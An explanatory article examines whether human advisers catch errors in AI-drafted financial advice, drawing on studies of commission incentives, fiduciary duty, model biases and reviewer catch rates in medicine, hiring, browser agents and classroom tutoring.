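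The simulation also showed persistent faults in the advice. If shares rise faster than bonds, a portfolio becomes riskier unless the owner rebalances it by selling some shares. GPT-5.2 mostly advised people on where to put new savings and let the existing mix drift. After a job loss, it told people to cut their spending by about half, in line with their income, even when they had savings to draw on. In retirement, more than 98% of its recommended withdrawals were at or below 4% of savings a year. Many human advisers also use 4% as a rule of thumb, but it was too frugal by the standard of the economic model. A more detailed prompt reduced the problems with spending and withdrawals but didn't fix the lack of rebalancing. An adviser could improve the advice somewhat by writing a more detailed prompt, even without checking the answer.

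Older models made mistakes much closer to those of the Boston advisers. Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann, in *Biased echoes*, tested chatbots from the GPT-3.5 period and found that they recommended putting more than half of the money into active funds or individual stocks. The chatbots also favoured heavily traded stocks. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had similar problems. The prompts and measures differ from those in the 2026 simulation, so better models may not explain all of the improvement.

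Models also have trouble tailoring advice to clients. *One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) gave GPT-4o and three GPT-5.4 models 1,000 invented client profiles and measured which facts drove the recommendations. In most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57–88% of the predictive weight and income for very little. The largest GPT-5.4 model's recommendations depended more evenly on the different facts. Each recommendation could look sensible by itself, so a reviewer who sees one draft at a time would struggle to notice the pattern.

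### Do they make the same mistakes?

Only some of them. The last column of this table is inference, because none of these studies asked advisers to review AI drafts.

| Feature of the draft | Advisers' own tendency | Models' tendency | Likely result of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets on past winners | Many do this with their own money | Less common in recent general advice, but still present in return forecasts | Many advisers approve it |
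| Cheap index funds | Many prefer active funds | Recent models favour diversified funds | Some advisers make the draft worse |
| Too little risk for the client | They usually recommend more | Common, but varies by model | Many advisers correct it |
| Withdrawals fixed at 4% | Many use the same rule | Very common | Most advisers approve it |
| Too much weight on stated risk tolerance | They tailor weakly, but may know more facts | Common, but less so in the largest GPT-5.4 model | Advisers correct it when a missing fact stands out |

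The evidence on whether models favor past winners is mixed because the results depend on the task. Chen, Green and colleagues (2024), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that ChatGPT put too much weight on recent performance when forecasting stock returns, as human investors do. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) found the same tendency in a later test. But when Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, gave models arguments for and against investments, most preferred contrarian strategies, which go against recent trends. An adviser who asks for a suitable mix of funds may get a sound index portfolio, while one who asks which fund will do best next year may get last year's winner and agree with the choice.

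Studies outside finance suggest that people and models fail on partly different cases. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four AI models tried to identify fake images presented as legal evidence. The correlation between a person being right and a model being right was 0.26–0.34, compared with 0.66–0.84 between two models. In the AI safety tasks that Shi and colleagues studied, at least one of the human raters or the model was right on about 78% of items, while the model alone was right on 65%. Reaching 78% would require someone who always knew which answer to trust.

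Financial advisers' mistakes may overlap with models' mistakes more than this. Models learn from text that includes much conventional financial advice, which is probably how they learned the 4% rule. People and models can also both get difficult cases wrong, and *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports this in breast X-ray screening.

The same paper proposes that hospitals test clinicians and AI on identical cases and count the errors they share. An advice firm could do this with old client files. Someone would first have to decide what the right advice had been. If the firm gives that job to an adviser who also believes in buying past winners, the test will miss the shared errors it is meant to count.

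## How pay changes what advisers recommend and check

An adviser who believes a bad fund is good will approve it regardless of how much they earn from it. Other advisers can see that a recommendation is poor but make more money if they don't correct it. Economists have modelled that choice, and researchers in India and the US have measured how strongly pay affects it.

### The adviser's choice

Inderst and Ottaviani (2012), in *Financial Advice*, model an adviser who recommends one of two products, A or B, only one of which suits the client. After hearing about the client's circumstances, the adviser believes with probability q that A is the suitable one. The suppliers pay the adviser a commission of f_A if the client buys A and f_B if the client buys B. The adviser also suffers a penalty, w, if the client buys the unsuitable product. That penalty could come from a lawsuit or a damaged reputation,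 but also from a professional code or a bad conscience, so the model doesn't assume that advisers care only about money.

Recommending A is worth f_A − w(1 − q) to the adviser, and recommending B is worth f_B − wq. So the adviser recommends A whenever:

f_A − f_B > w(1 − 2q)

The left side is the extra commission on A. The bracket on the right is how much more likely A is than B to be unsuitable. If both products pay the same, the adviser recommends whichever is more likely to suit the client. If A pays more, the adviser will sometimes recommend A despite believing B is better for the client.

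The two funds from earlier pay 4% and 1% on a $250,000 investment, a difference of $7,500. If the adviser thinks there is a 30% chance that the 4% fund is the suitable one, the bracket is 0.4, and they will recommend that fund unless w is more than $18,750. If they are certain that the 4% fund is wrong, any w above $7,500 will stop them. So commissions affect close calls first. An adviser reviewing an AI draft may often have only a vague doubt about it, which a commission can easily outweigh.

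Other kinds of pay can also bias advice. In *Misselling through Agents*, an earlier model by Inderst and Ottaviani, agents have to find customers before advising them. Pay that rewards finding customers also tempts agents to recommend the product to everyone they find. *When Liability is Not Enough* (2022) shows that bonuses can distort advice even when neither product has an advantage over the other. For example, if a bonus depends on reaching a sales target, an adviser's recommendation to one client may depend on what the adviser has already sold to others.

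### Life insurance in India

For *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013) sent auditors posing as customers to life insurance agents in two large Indian cities. Agents there sell two main kinds of policy. Term insurance pays out only if the client dies within a set period. Whole-life insurance (here including similar "endowment" policies) combines cover with savings and costs far more.

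The savings part is a bad deal. One endowment policy from the state-owned Life Insurance Corporation cost a 35-year-old man Rs 25,186 a year for 16 years and covered him for 25. He could instead have bought term cover for Rs 2,767 a year and put the difference into government savings certificates paying 8%. His family would then have received more no matter which year he died, and after 25 years he would have had about 50% more money. This makes the endowment policy a *dominated product*, meaning that an available alternative is better for the client in some respect and worse in none. The policy penalizes missed payments, which might help people who struggle to save, but other Indian savings products do this too and pay better returns.

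Agents have a good reason to prefer to sell whole-life plans. One bank capped first-year commission at 35% of the premium on whole-life plans and 25% on term plans. At those rates, an agent would earn about Rs 8,800 in the first year from the endowment policy above and about Rs 700 from the term cover.

In the first two dozen pilot visits, every agent proposed a whole-life or endowment policy. The researchers then changed the script so that the auditors asked for cover against risk and said they preferred to save in a bank. In 60 pilot visits with the new script, agents correctly recommended only term insurance 9% of the time.

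The main experiment had 557 visits. The researchers randomly varied what the auditor needed, which product the auditor had heard was good, and whether that advice came from a friend or from another insurance agent. Auditors who needed whole life said they lacked the discipline to save on their own. The table shows how often agents recommended any term insurance, including as an addition to whole life.

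| Client needs | Client has heard good things about | Heard from a friend | Heard from another agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Term | 25% | 26% |
| Term | Whole life | 9% | 19% |
| Whole life | Term | 12% | 12% |
| Whole life | Whole life | 3% | 1% |

Clients' beliefs affected the advice about as much as their needs did. Agents were 10 percentage points more likely to recommend term insurance to clients who had heard good things about it, and 12 points more likely to recommend it to clients who needed it. They followed a client's opinion just as much when it contradicted what the client had said about their needs, which suggests they weren't just treating the opinion as a clue to those needs.

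Even agents who recommended term insurance usually added it to a whole-life policy. Agents recommended term alone to only 5% of the clients who needed term, and whole life alone to 74% of them. The total premium agents suggested hardly changed with the client's needs or beliefs. According to the auditors, agents typically began by working out how much the client could afford each month, not how much cover the client needed.

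In the third row of the table, clients needed whole life insurance, which also paid the agent more, yet agents were more likely to suggest term insurance when the client had heard it was good. The size of the commission alone doesn't explain this. An agent earns nothing if the client walks out, so agreeing with a mistaken client can earn the agent more than correcting them. This could matter for AI advice too, because an adviser paid only for completed sales has a reason to go along with a client who already favors a chatbot's recommendation.

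Mentioning another agent to signal competition had no overall effect on the advice. Among clients who needed term insurance but leaned towards whole life, however, the chance of a term recommendation rose from 9% to 19%. That difference is statistically significant, but it comes from roughly 7 of 75 visits against 11 of 57, and the published version's abstract doesn't mention competition. Agents also didn't become more likely to recommend term insurance alone to these clients. Getting a second opinion is still sensible because it's cheap, but this experiment is weak evidence that it improves the advice much.

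In a separate experiment, auditors who presented themselves as familiar with insurance were about 10 percentage points more likely to receive a recommendation that included term insurance, though again not term insurance alone.

Commissions don't explain all the bad advice. In the published version, Anagol and colleagues (2017) added a survey of agents and attributed the bad advice partly to the agents' limited product knowledge. The official study guide for Indian agents stated that no other product could replicate whole life insurance. Some agents may therefore have believed in what they sold, like the Canadian advisers who bought expensive active funds for themselves.

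### What agents did when they had to disclose a commission

In July 2010 India's insurance regulator began requiring agents to disclose their commission on unit-linked policies, a kind of whole-life policy that invests the savings in shares. Agents already had to disclose the total charges, so the new rule added only the share that went to the agent. Anagol and colleagues compared 149 visits before the rule with 108 after it, in which the auditors asked specifically about unit-linked policies.

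Agents recommended unit-linked policies in 80–90% of visits each week before the disclosure rule and 40–65% afterwards. After adjusting for differences in who the auditors visited and where, the fall was about 19 percentage points. Recommendations of ordinary whole-life policies, which also paid high commissions but didn't require disclosure, rose by almost as much, while recommendations of term insurance didn't increase.

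The rule probably caused the fall, which came right after the rule began. The comparison is imperfect because more of the later visits were to agents of the state insurer, but the fall also appears among those agents alone. Asking the agent about commissions made no detectable difference before or after the rule.

Laboratory studies have found other ways for disclosure to backfire, but here the rule failed because advisers could switch to recommending policies it didn't cover. A rule covering every policy might have worked better, but this study can't show whether it would have. The same problem could arise with AI if a firm had to disclose that AI drafted a recommendation but not that the adviser chose the fund from a list of high-commission products. The adviser could then let commissions influence the choice of fund without having to disclose it.

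### Two versions of the same bond

US brokers who sold reverse convertible bonds had less of an excuse than insurance agents, who can claim that whole life insurance suits some people. A reverse convertible pays high fixed interest, but if a particular company's share price falls below a set level, the investor may get back shares instead of the full sum invested. Egan (2014), in *Brokers vs. Retail Investors*, found that banks often issued two of these bonds on the same day, at the same price and with the same risks but different interest rates.

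On 30 June 2008, JPMorgan Chase issued two one-year bonds linked to Microsoft shares. One paid 11.25% interest and the other paid 9%. The bank paid brokers 2.15% of the investment for selling the better bond and 3.09% for selling the worse one. Investors bought more than ten times as much of the worse one.

Of the 3,066 bonds in the data, issued between 2008 and 2012, 142 were better or worse versions of another bond. On average, the better version paid 1.6 percentage points more interest, but brokers earned 1.12 percentage points more for selling the worse one. That difference in fees is half the average fee across all the bonds, which was 2.24%. Investors bought 16% more of the worse versions.

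Egan concludes that brokers were steering clients towards the worse bond, because clients' failure to shop around would not explain this pattern. If investors came across the two versions equally often, everyone who saw the better one first would buy it and some of those who saw the worse one first would keep looking, so the better one should sell more. The data don't show what each broker knew, and some may have been unaware of the better version, but a broker has little reason to look for a bond that pays them less.

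Egan then used an economic model to estimate that investors' risk-adjusted returns would rise by about 0.8 percentage points if brokers always had to show clients the month's best bond linked to a given share. If clients could instead search the whole market at no cost, their returns would rise by about 5 points. These estimates depend on the model and assume that banks would keep issuing the same bonds. They suggest that brokers' pay causes a substantial loss but that the difficulty of finding better products causes a much larger one.

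AI might help with that larger problem, because software can compare every available bond in seconds. But if the client sees only what the broker passes on, the broker could still swap the best bond for its twin and earn an extra $112 on the same $10,000.

### Does a stricter legal duty help?

A fiduciary duty can improve advice without changing commissions, because it raises w, the amount an adviser loses by making a bad recommendation. The best evidence comes from US sales of deferred annuities, retirement products in which the client's money grows for some years and can then provide an income. In *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2025) found that fiduciary duty led clients to buy annuities whose risk-adjusted returns were 0.25 percentage points a year higher.

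From 2013 to 2015, the period studied, courts in some US states treated brokers as fiduciaries and courts in others didn't. Advisers registered as both brokers and investment advisers had a fiduciary duty in every state. The study compared brokers in neighbouring counties on either side of a state border, and used the dually registered advisers to check for other differences between the two sides. Returns on the products those advisers sold barely changed at the border, which makes it more plausible that the law caused the brokers' improvement.

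The 2023 version of the paper puts the average annuity sold by the border-county brokers at about $119,000, so the gain is worth roughly $300 a year. The gain came from changes in which annuities the brokers sold. Those with a fiduciary duty sold fewer variable annuities and more fixed indexed annuities. Variable annuities let clients invest in a range of funds and often carry complicated options, while fixed indexed annuities protect clients from losses. The variable annuities that brokers with a fiduciary duty did sell offered more funds and better-rated ones.

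The duty also reduced the number of broker firms by 16%. The total number of firms selling annuities fell by about 9%, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi used a model to test whether fiduciary duty improves advice on average only by driving out bad firms. They concluded that most firms would change their advice rather than leave. The exits came mainly from the fixed costs of complying, which affect good and bad firms alike.

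Fewer firms doesn't necessarily mean that fewer people get advice. The January 2020 version reported no fall in the volume of annuities sold, though this claim is missing from the abstracts of later versions. All the sales data come from one large company, so they can't show how many people gave up on getting advice.

A proposed national rule seems to have had a larger effect. In April 2015 the US Department of Labor proposed holding brokers to a fiduciary standard when they advised on retirement accounts. *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (Egan, Ge and Tang, 2022) found that variable annuity sales were four times as sensitive to brokers' financial interests as to investors', and that sales of high-expense annuities fell by 52% after the proposal. According to the paper's 2020 version, insurers also made more low-expense annuities available, so the rule may have changed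 which products brokers could offer as well as which ones they recommended.

Sales of all variable annuities fell too, by 19%, from $32 billion in the first quarter of 2015 to $26 billion a year later, as InvestmentNews reported in *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities*. A before-and-after comparison like this can pick up other changes in the market, so the border study is better evidence of cause and effect. Some clients who would have bought a variable annuity probably bought something cheaper, and others may have bought nothing. Egan and colleagues estimate that investors were better off overall. A federal appeals court struck down the rule in 2018.

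### Banning commissions

The Netherlands banned commission in 2014, after the UK had done so. BETTER FINANCE, a group that lobbies for investors, reports in its *Evidence Paper on Detrimental Effects of Inducements* (2022) that only the fee-based model remains in both countries. In the Inderst and Ottaviani model, a ban makes the commissions f_A and f_B equal, so advisers who know which product is better should recommend it.

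The practical benefit of a ban is harder to measure than that of fiduciary duty. A national ban applies to every adviser at once, so researchers can't compare neighbouring counties with and without it. The UK also raised the qualifications advisers needed at about the same time, and either change could have improved advice. *Costly Financial Advice*, an early version of Linnainmaa and colleagues' Canadian study, also warned that a ban would do little about sincere mistakes.

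The main argument against banning commissions is that it could put people off advice, because they would have to pay for it openly. Adviser use fell after Canada tightened its registration rules, which makes this plausible, though those rules didn't concern pay. Clients with small sums would presumably drop out first, since a flat fee takes a larger share of their money. Commissions can also have benefits. In Inderst and Ottaviani's analysis, they can steer clients towards products that cost less to provide, if those clients are already wary of bias.

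A ban on commissions therefore probably makes advisers' choice of products less biased and probably leaves some people without an adviser, but the evidence here doesn't show how large either effect is.

### When checking an AI draft pays

So far the adviser has known, or at least suspected, which product is worse. With an AI draft, the adviser first has to decide whether to look. Consider one who earns a fixed amount for each completed proposal, so that time spent checking is time not spent on the next one. Leaving aside wrong overrides, a check pays for the adviser only if:

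AI error rate × chance of finding the error × personal penalty > cost of the check

The personal penalty is the average harm to the adviser from an uncaught error, including any guilt or embarrassment. The average includes errors that nobody traces back to the adviser. If one uncaught error in ten leads to the adviser losing $20,000, that loss adds $2,000 to the penalty.

Suppose a check costs the adviser $50 in lost time, the AI is wrong 2% of the time, and a check finds 60% of errors. If the penalty for each missed error is $2,000, a check saves the adviser 0.02 × 0.6 × $2,000 = $24 on average, which is less than its cost, so they skip it. If the penalty is $5,000, a check saves them $60 on average, so they check.

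As the AI improves, the left side of the formula shrinks while the cost of a check stays the same. The next table uses the $5,000 penalty and assumes an error costs the client $10,000.

| AI error rate | Value of a $50 check to the adviser | Value of the check to the client | Does the adviser check? | Clients who get wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $120 | $240 | Yes | 1.6% |
| 2% | $60 | $120 | Yes | 0.8% |
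| 1.5% | $45 | $90 | No | 1.5% |
| 1% | $30 | $60 | No | 1.0% |
| 0.5% | $15 | $30 | No | 0.5% |

The adviser stops checking when the AI's error rate falls below about 1.7%, so improving the AI from 2% errors to 1.5% nearly doubles the share of clients who get wrong advice. The error rate has to fall below 0.8% before clients are better off than they were with the 2% AI and an adviser who checked its advice.

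Skipping the check makes sense for the client too only when the error rate is below about 0.8%. Between 0.8% and 1.7%, the check is worth more than it costs, but the adviser skips it because someone else bears most of the loss. With a $2,000 penalty, this range runs from 0.8% to about 4.2%.

A firm or regulator could raise the penalty as the AI improves. To keep this adviser checking, the penalty would need to be above about $8,300 at a 1% error rate and $83,000 at 0.1%. At the lower rate, though, checking every draft would cost far more than it saved the client.

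Few advisers will do this arithmetic. Some check everything out of habit or professional pride, and others check nothing because nobody has ever complained. But an adviser who has reviewed 200 drafts and found only two or three mistakes will probably conclude, without calculating anything, that checking is rarely worth the time.

### Errors that pay the adviser

The formula above assumes that correcting an error doesn't affect the adviser's income, but with commissions it often does. Suppose the AI's draft puts $60,000 into a fund that pays 4% commission when a more suitable one pays 1%. Correcting this loses the adviser $1,800 in commission but avoids the $5,000 penalty, for a net gain of $3,200. If all errors were like this one, the check would be worth about $38 to the adviser, less than the $50 it costs. If the AI instead chose the 1% fund when the 4% fund was more suitable, correcting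 the error would earn the adviser an extra $1,800, and the check would be worth about $82.

If the commission were large enough, an adviser who could check the draft for free would still have a financial reason not to correct a mistake. If the draft wrongly put the client's whole $250,000 into the 4% fund, correcting it would cost the adviser $7,500. An adviser facing a $5,000 penalty would be better off financially leaving the mistake in place.

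An adviser can see at a glance how much a draft would pay them, but not whether it is wrong. They may naturally check drafts that pay unusually little and approve the ones that pay well. Suppose an unbiased AI makes 100 errors that raise the adviser's income and 100 that lower it. If the adviser catches 60 of the errors that lower it and none that raise it, 140 errors reach clients, and 71% of them favour the adviser. Each correction improved the advice, but together they made the errors that remain biased in the adviser's favour. Someone who reviewed only the corrections would not see this bias.

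The Indian audits suggest that advisers will also leave in errors the client likes. If a client is keen on last year's best fund and the AI has recommended it, an adviser who corrects the draft faces an awkward conversation and may lose the sale. The adviser risks less by correcting a mistake that the client would object to anyway.

Banning commissions would remove the $1,800 incentive to leave an error uncorrected, and a fiduciary duty would raise the penalty for doing so. Neither would reduce the time it takes to check a draft. An adviser who charges a flat fee per financial plan has no reason to favour expensive funds, but still earns more per hour by approving drafts quickly.

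No study appears to have tested directly whether advisers leave AI errors uncorrected when those errors raise their pay. Evidence from insurance agents and brokers makes it likely, but the agents and brokers were choosing what to sell, whereas a reviewer only has to leave an error in place. That may feel more excusable, especially when the adviser can blame the software. But AI tools can record each draft and the adviser's changes, which makes it easier to catch someone who corrects only the errors that cost them money. Researchers could test the effect of pay fairly simply by planting errors of equal harm to the client in a set of AI drafts, randomly varying whether each error raises or lowers the adviser's commission, and comparing how often advisers correct each kind.

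## How often professionals catch AI errors

The 32% catch rate in the earlier calculations was invented. Experiments in medicine, recruitment and banking provide real figures for comparison, but few measure a catch rate directly and none had a financial adviser review an AI draft.

### Doctors who saw a wrong answer

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a tool that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and uses a language model to write answers with citations. They rated whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then keep or change their own. The researchers didn't plant any errors because CORA already made enough.

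The doctors were right 70.8% of the time alone and 82.6% of the time after seeing CORA's answer, so the tool helped them. But an intermediary is supposed to improve on the tool's answers. The study's counts are enough to calculate whether these doctors did.

| Doctor's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Doctor right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
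| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, or 12.5%. The doctors' final answers were right in 31 of those 92, a catch rate of 34%. Before they saw CORA's answer, they had been right in 48 of them, or 52%.

The doctors also ended up wrong in 67 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right, a wrong override rate of about 10%. In 61 of these, the doctor saw the right answer and didn't adopt it. CORA alone would have been right 87.5% of the time, about 5 percentage points more often than the doctors who used it. With these catch and override rates, the break-even formula shows that the doctors would improve on a tool that was wrong more than about 24% of the time. CORA was wrong 12.5% of the time.

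The last row of the table covers cases where the doctor and CORA both started out wrong. No doctor in these cases went on to reach the correct answer. Doctors also tended to miss the same questions as CORA. Working alone, they were wrong on 48% of the questions that CORA got wrong but only 27% of those it got right.

The comparison underrates the doctors because an exam question puts all the relevant facts on the page. In a clinic, their main advantage is that they can examine the patient and ask about last month's new medication. But the doctors also had to commit to an answer before seeing CORA's, which an adviser who opens a finished draft usually hasn't done, so in that respect the comparison overrates them.

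When a doctor was right and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where none of the sources seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one did. Trusting the citations was reasonable on average, since CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most raters saw support and 66% of the others. These are small numbers of cases, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the citations at random, so the questions with misleading sources may just have been harder.

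Randomised trials suggest the same. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper that tests language models on second opinions, describes one by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate at diagnosing written cases. Visual explanations didn't remove the effect. The paper also covers three trials of doctors with ordinary AI help. GPT-4 didn't significantly improve diagnosis in one, and in another it improved decisions about patient care but doctors took more time. The third, from 2026, found better diagnosis whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Doctors with AI didn't clearly outperform the AI alone in any of the three.

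### Recruiters and bankers with a biased system

Some faults, such as discrimination, don't show up in any single output. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on discrimination by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and said whom they would hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had done well.

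A third of the professionals chose without AI. Another third got recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got them from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told both AI groups which kind of system they had, and warned those with the generic system that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two systems equally closely. Without AI, they had favoured women and Germans. With the generic system, they discriminated against women and Italians. With the fair system, they no longer favoured women but were still biased on nationality. The warning therefore didn't stop the generic system's bias from reaching the final decisions.

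The professionals often went against the AI's grades, so deference does not explain this result. Even when a system graded one applicant two steps above the other, they picked the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by following either system every time, but the groups with AI earned no more than the group without it.

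People can reject much of an AI system's advice and still pass on its bias, because rejecting advice only removes a bias if people reject the biased part. A reviewer who overrides at random weakens the useful and discriminatory parts of the advice equally, and the remaining bias is still in the same direction. The professionals' overrides weren't quite random, since Gaudeul and colleagues found that they partly served the professionals' own preferences among applicants.

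These results don't measure how often professionals catch errors, because a single choice of a man over a woman can't be identified as an error. The bias is visible only across hundreds of choices, and each professional saw 12. An adviser would have the same difficulty noticing that a tool leaned slightly towards one company's funds.

In interviews afterwards, participants asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. They also said they lacked feedback on whether their decisions, or the AI's, had turned out well. Financial advisers may wait even longer for feedback, since the problems with a retirement plan can take 20 years to appear.

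### Checking an agent's work

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, so its reviewer has more to check than a final answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at once. They could read a log of every step, watch the browser and take over at any point.

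Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the person and the agent together got the wrong result in 16 of 31 attempts at tasks that need no special training: 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 to list a recipe site's tuna appetisers, and 10 of 12 to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. One participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in the shopping cart and believed it, but the cart held two.

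The researchers then tried other ways of presenting the agent's work, and asked participants to judge whether a finished answer was right. Participants found the fewest errors when they saw a flowchart of the agent's process. The final design showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped participants find errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, but hardly changed their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. These estimates are rough because there were 12 participants, but the added confidence is a drawback in a reviewing tool, since a confident reviewer has less reason to look again.

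People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. An adviser who gets a tidy account of how the software narrowed 3,000 funds to four could make the same mistake by judging the account without looking closely at the funds.

### Live review in a classroom

People may behave differently in an experiment than with a real client waiting. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and the maths platform Eedi, 2025) reports what reviewers did in live use, during a trial in five UK secondary schools in May and June 2025. An AI model drafted chat messages to pupils aged 13 to 15 who had got a maths question wrong. Seventeen tutors, all qualified teachers, read the drafts before pupils saw them and were told to revise each one until they would be happy to send it as their own.

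The tutors sent 74.4% of the AI's 3,617 draft messages unchanged, or 76.4% including those where they changed only a character or two, typically an emoji. After a session with the supervised AI, pupils answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after a session with a human tutor alone. The 95% interval for that difference runs from −1.4 to 12.4 points, so the AI sessions were probably at least as good, but the size of any advantage is unclear.

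The approval rate is harder to interpret than it looks. Suppose a reviewer gets 1,000 drafts and approves 900 of them. All of the following are possible:

| Wrong drafts from the AI | Wrong drafts the reviewer corrects | Wrong drafts sent | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| 100 | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| 300 | 100 | 200 | 33% |

In the second row, the reviewer changes 100 drafts more or less at random, and an observer who saw only the approval rate couldn't distinguish this from perfect review. The approval rate does limit how many errors the reviewer could have corrected, since any errors in unchanged drafts remain. If an audit later found that 20% of the drafts had been wrong, a reviewer who approved 90% must have let through at least half of the wrong drafts. Calculating the actual catch rate requires someone to check the approved drafts too.

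The classroom trial seems to have checked for errors only in the 926 messages that tutors had edited or rewritten. Tutors reviewed these afterwards and found nothing harmful and five factual errors, which the LearnLM Team reports as 0.1% of all 3,617 drafts. That figure leaves out any factual errors in the 2,691 messages that went out unchanged. There may well have been very few, because the maths was elementary for the tutors and the software gave the model the question, the pupil's answer and an explanation of the likely misconception. The trial also had no group of pupils who used the AI without a tutor, so it can't show how much the tutors' review added.

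The edits do show what the tutors thought they were adding. In 44% of them, the tutor changed the pace, often because the AI kept asking probing questions after the pupil had understood and wanted to move on. In another 20%, the tutor adjusted the tone. Like the adviser who knows about the house purchase, these tutors used information about the person they were helping that the model lacked.

The tutoring case also shows that the rough test from Schoeffer and colleagues depends on what counts as wrong. Under that test, a reviewer must be doing harm if the share of drafts they change is more than twice the share that are wrong. Tutors who changed a quarter of the messages fail badly if only factual errors count, but they may pass easily if a correct question put to an exasperated 14-year-old also counts as wrong.

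A low approval rate can be just as misleading, since it doesn't always mean that professionals are filtering heavily. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed records from 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that never got a response from anyone, so many of the unused drafts were unnecessary. Better prompts raised use from 12% to 20%.

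### What people in finance believe

In finance, the closest available figure from real work comes from a survey of what professionals believe. In *62% of financial services professionals say an AI-generated error has reached a client*, Macabacus (2026), which sells software for producing and checking financial documents, reports that 62% of respondents believed an AI error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past 12 months. Headlines in September 2026 mentioned only clients, but some of the errors may have gone no further than a manager.

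The announcement adds that 46% said an error had "probably" got into a finished document without anyone catching it. Randall (2026), in *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*, reads this as 46% of the 62%. If so, about a third of all respondents were reporting something firmer than a guess. If it means 46% of everyone, only 16% were. On either reading, respondents can't have directly observed errors that nobody noticed.

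Macabacus surveyed its own users and doesn't say how many responded. The survey is decent evidence that people who work with AI drafts don't fully trust how those drafts are checked. It is poor evidence of how often errors get through, and it can't provide a catch rate because it didn't count the errors the AI made or the ones reviewers corrected.

### Which errors reviewers can find

A catch rate is an average over errors, some much harder to find than others. The easiest to find are errors in facts that a reviewer can check against a source, such as a fund's annual charge or a drug dose. Finding one takes a few minutes and little expertise if the reviewer opens the source. A citation shows them where to look, but the dermatology study suggests that it can also make them trust the AI's answer too much.

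Checking an AI's source doesn't always reveal its error. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes a problem on which OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, in three attempts, took an extra minus sign from a paper about a related but different quantity. A reviewer who looked up the formula would have found the minus sign there, and would have caught the mistake only by noticing that the formula didn't apply. Similarly, an adviser could confirm that a tax allowance exists without realising that it is for married couples and the client is single.

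To catch an error of judgement, such as putting too much into shares for a client who panics when markets fall, a reviewer has to form their own opinion, and a better one than the AI's, because no document can settle the question. The tutors could often see that the AI was asking one question too many because they were following the pupil's replies as they came in.

Omissions are different again because nothing on the page arouses suspicion. In most of the failed attempts to list tuna appetisers, the agent hadn't scrolled through the site's appetiser section. It still produced a neat file of recipes, and someone checking each one would have found that it existed and contained tuna. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that a record of an agent's actions is a poor guide to sources it never investigated. An adviser will notice that a draft leaves out a client's third pension only if they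 know, from a file note or memory, that the client has three.

### Why reviewers miss them

A junior colleague who isn't sure of a figure may hesitate, leave a gap or add a question mark. A language model can state an invented charge as confidently as a real one, so the wording doesn't show where to check. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which people took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that the content was accurate. Experienced programmers similarly assume that code is correct if it passes its automated tests.

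Errors are also rare, and people get worse at spotting things they seldom see. The 17 tutors reviewed an average of 213 drafts each, and the later audit found five factual errors in total, so at least 12 of the tutors corrected none of these errors. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they are approving when an agent keeps asking for permission.

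A draft also anchors the reviewer, because people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own view. This may have happened to the raters in the study by Shi and colleagues. The dermatologists had written down their own answers first, which should have protected them, but they still gave up 17 of the 48 right answers that CORA contradicted.

Checking also takes time. According to Randall, 85% of respondents to the Macabacus survey take at least half an hour to check AI-generated work before a client sees it. At half an hour each, an adviser would need 20 hours to approve forty drafts. If the source is in another system or is a 90-page prospectus, the reviewer has even more reason to check only whether the draft looks right. The people supervising the browser agent were handling three tasks at once, as many of them said they would want to do in real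 life.

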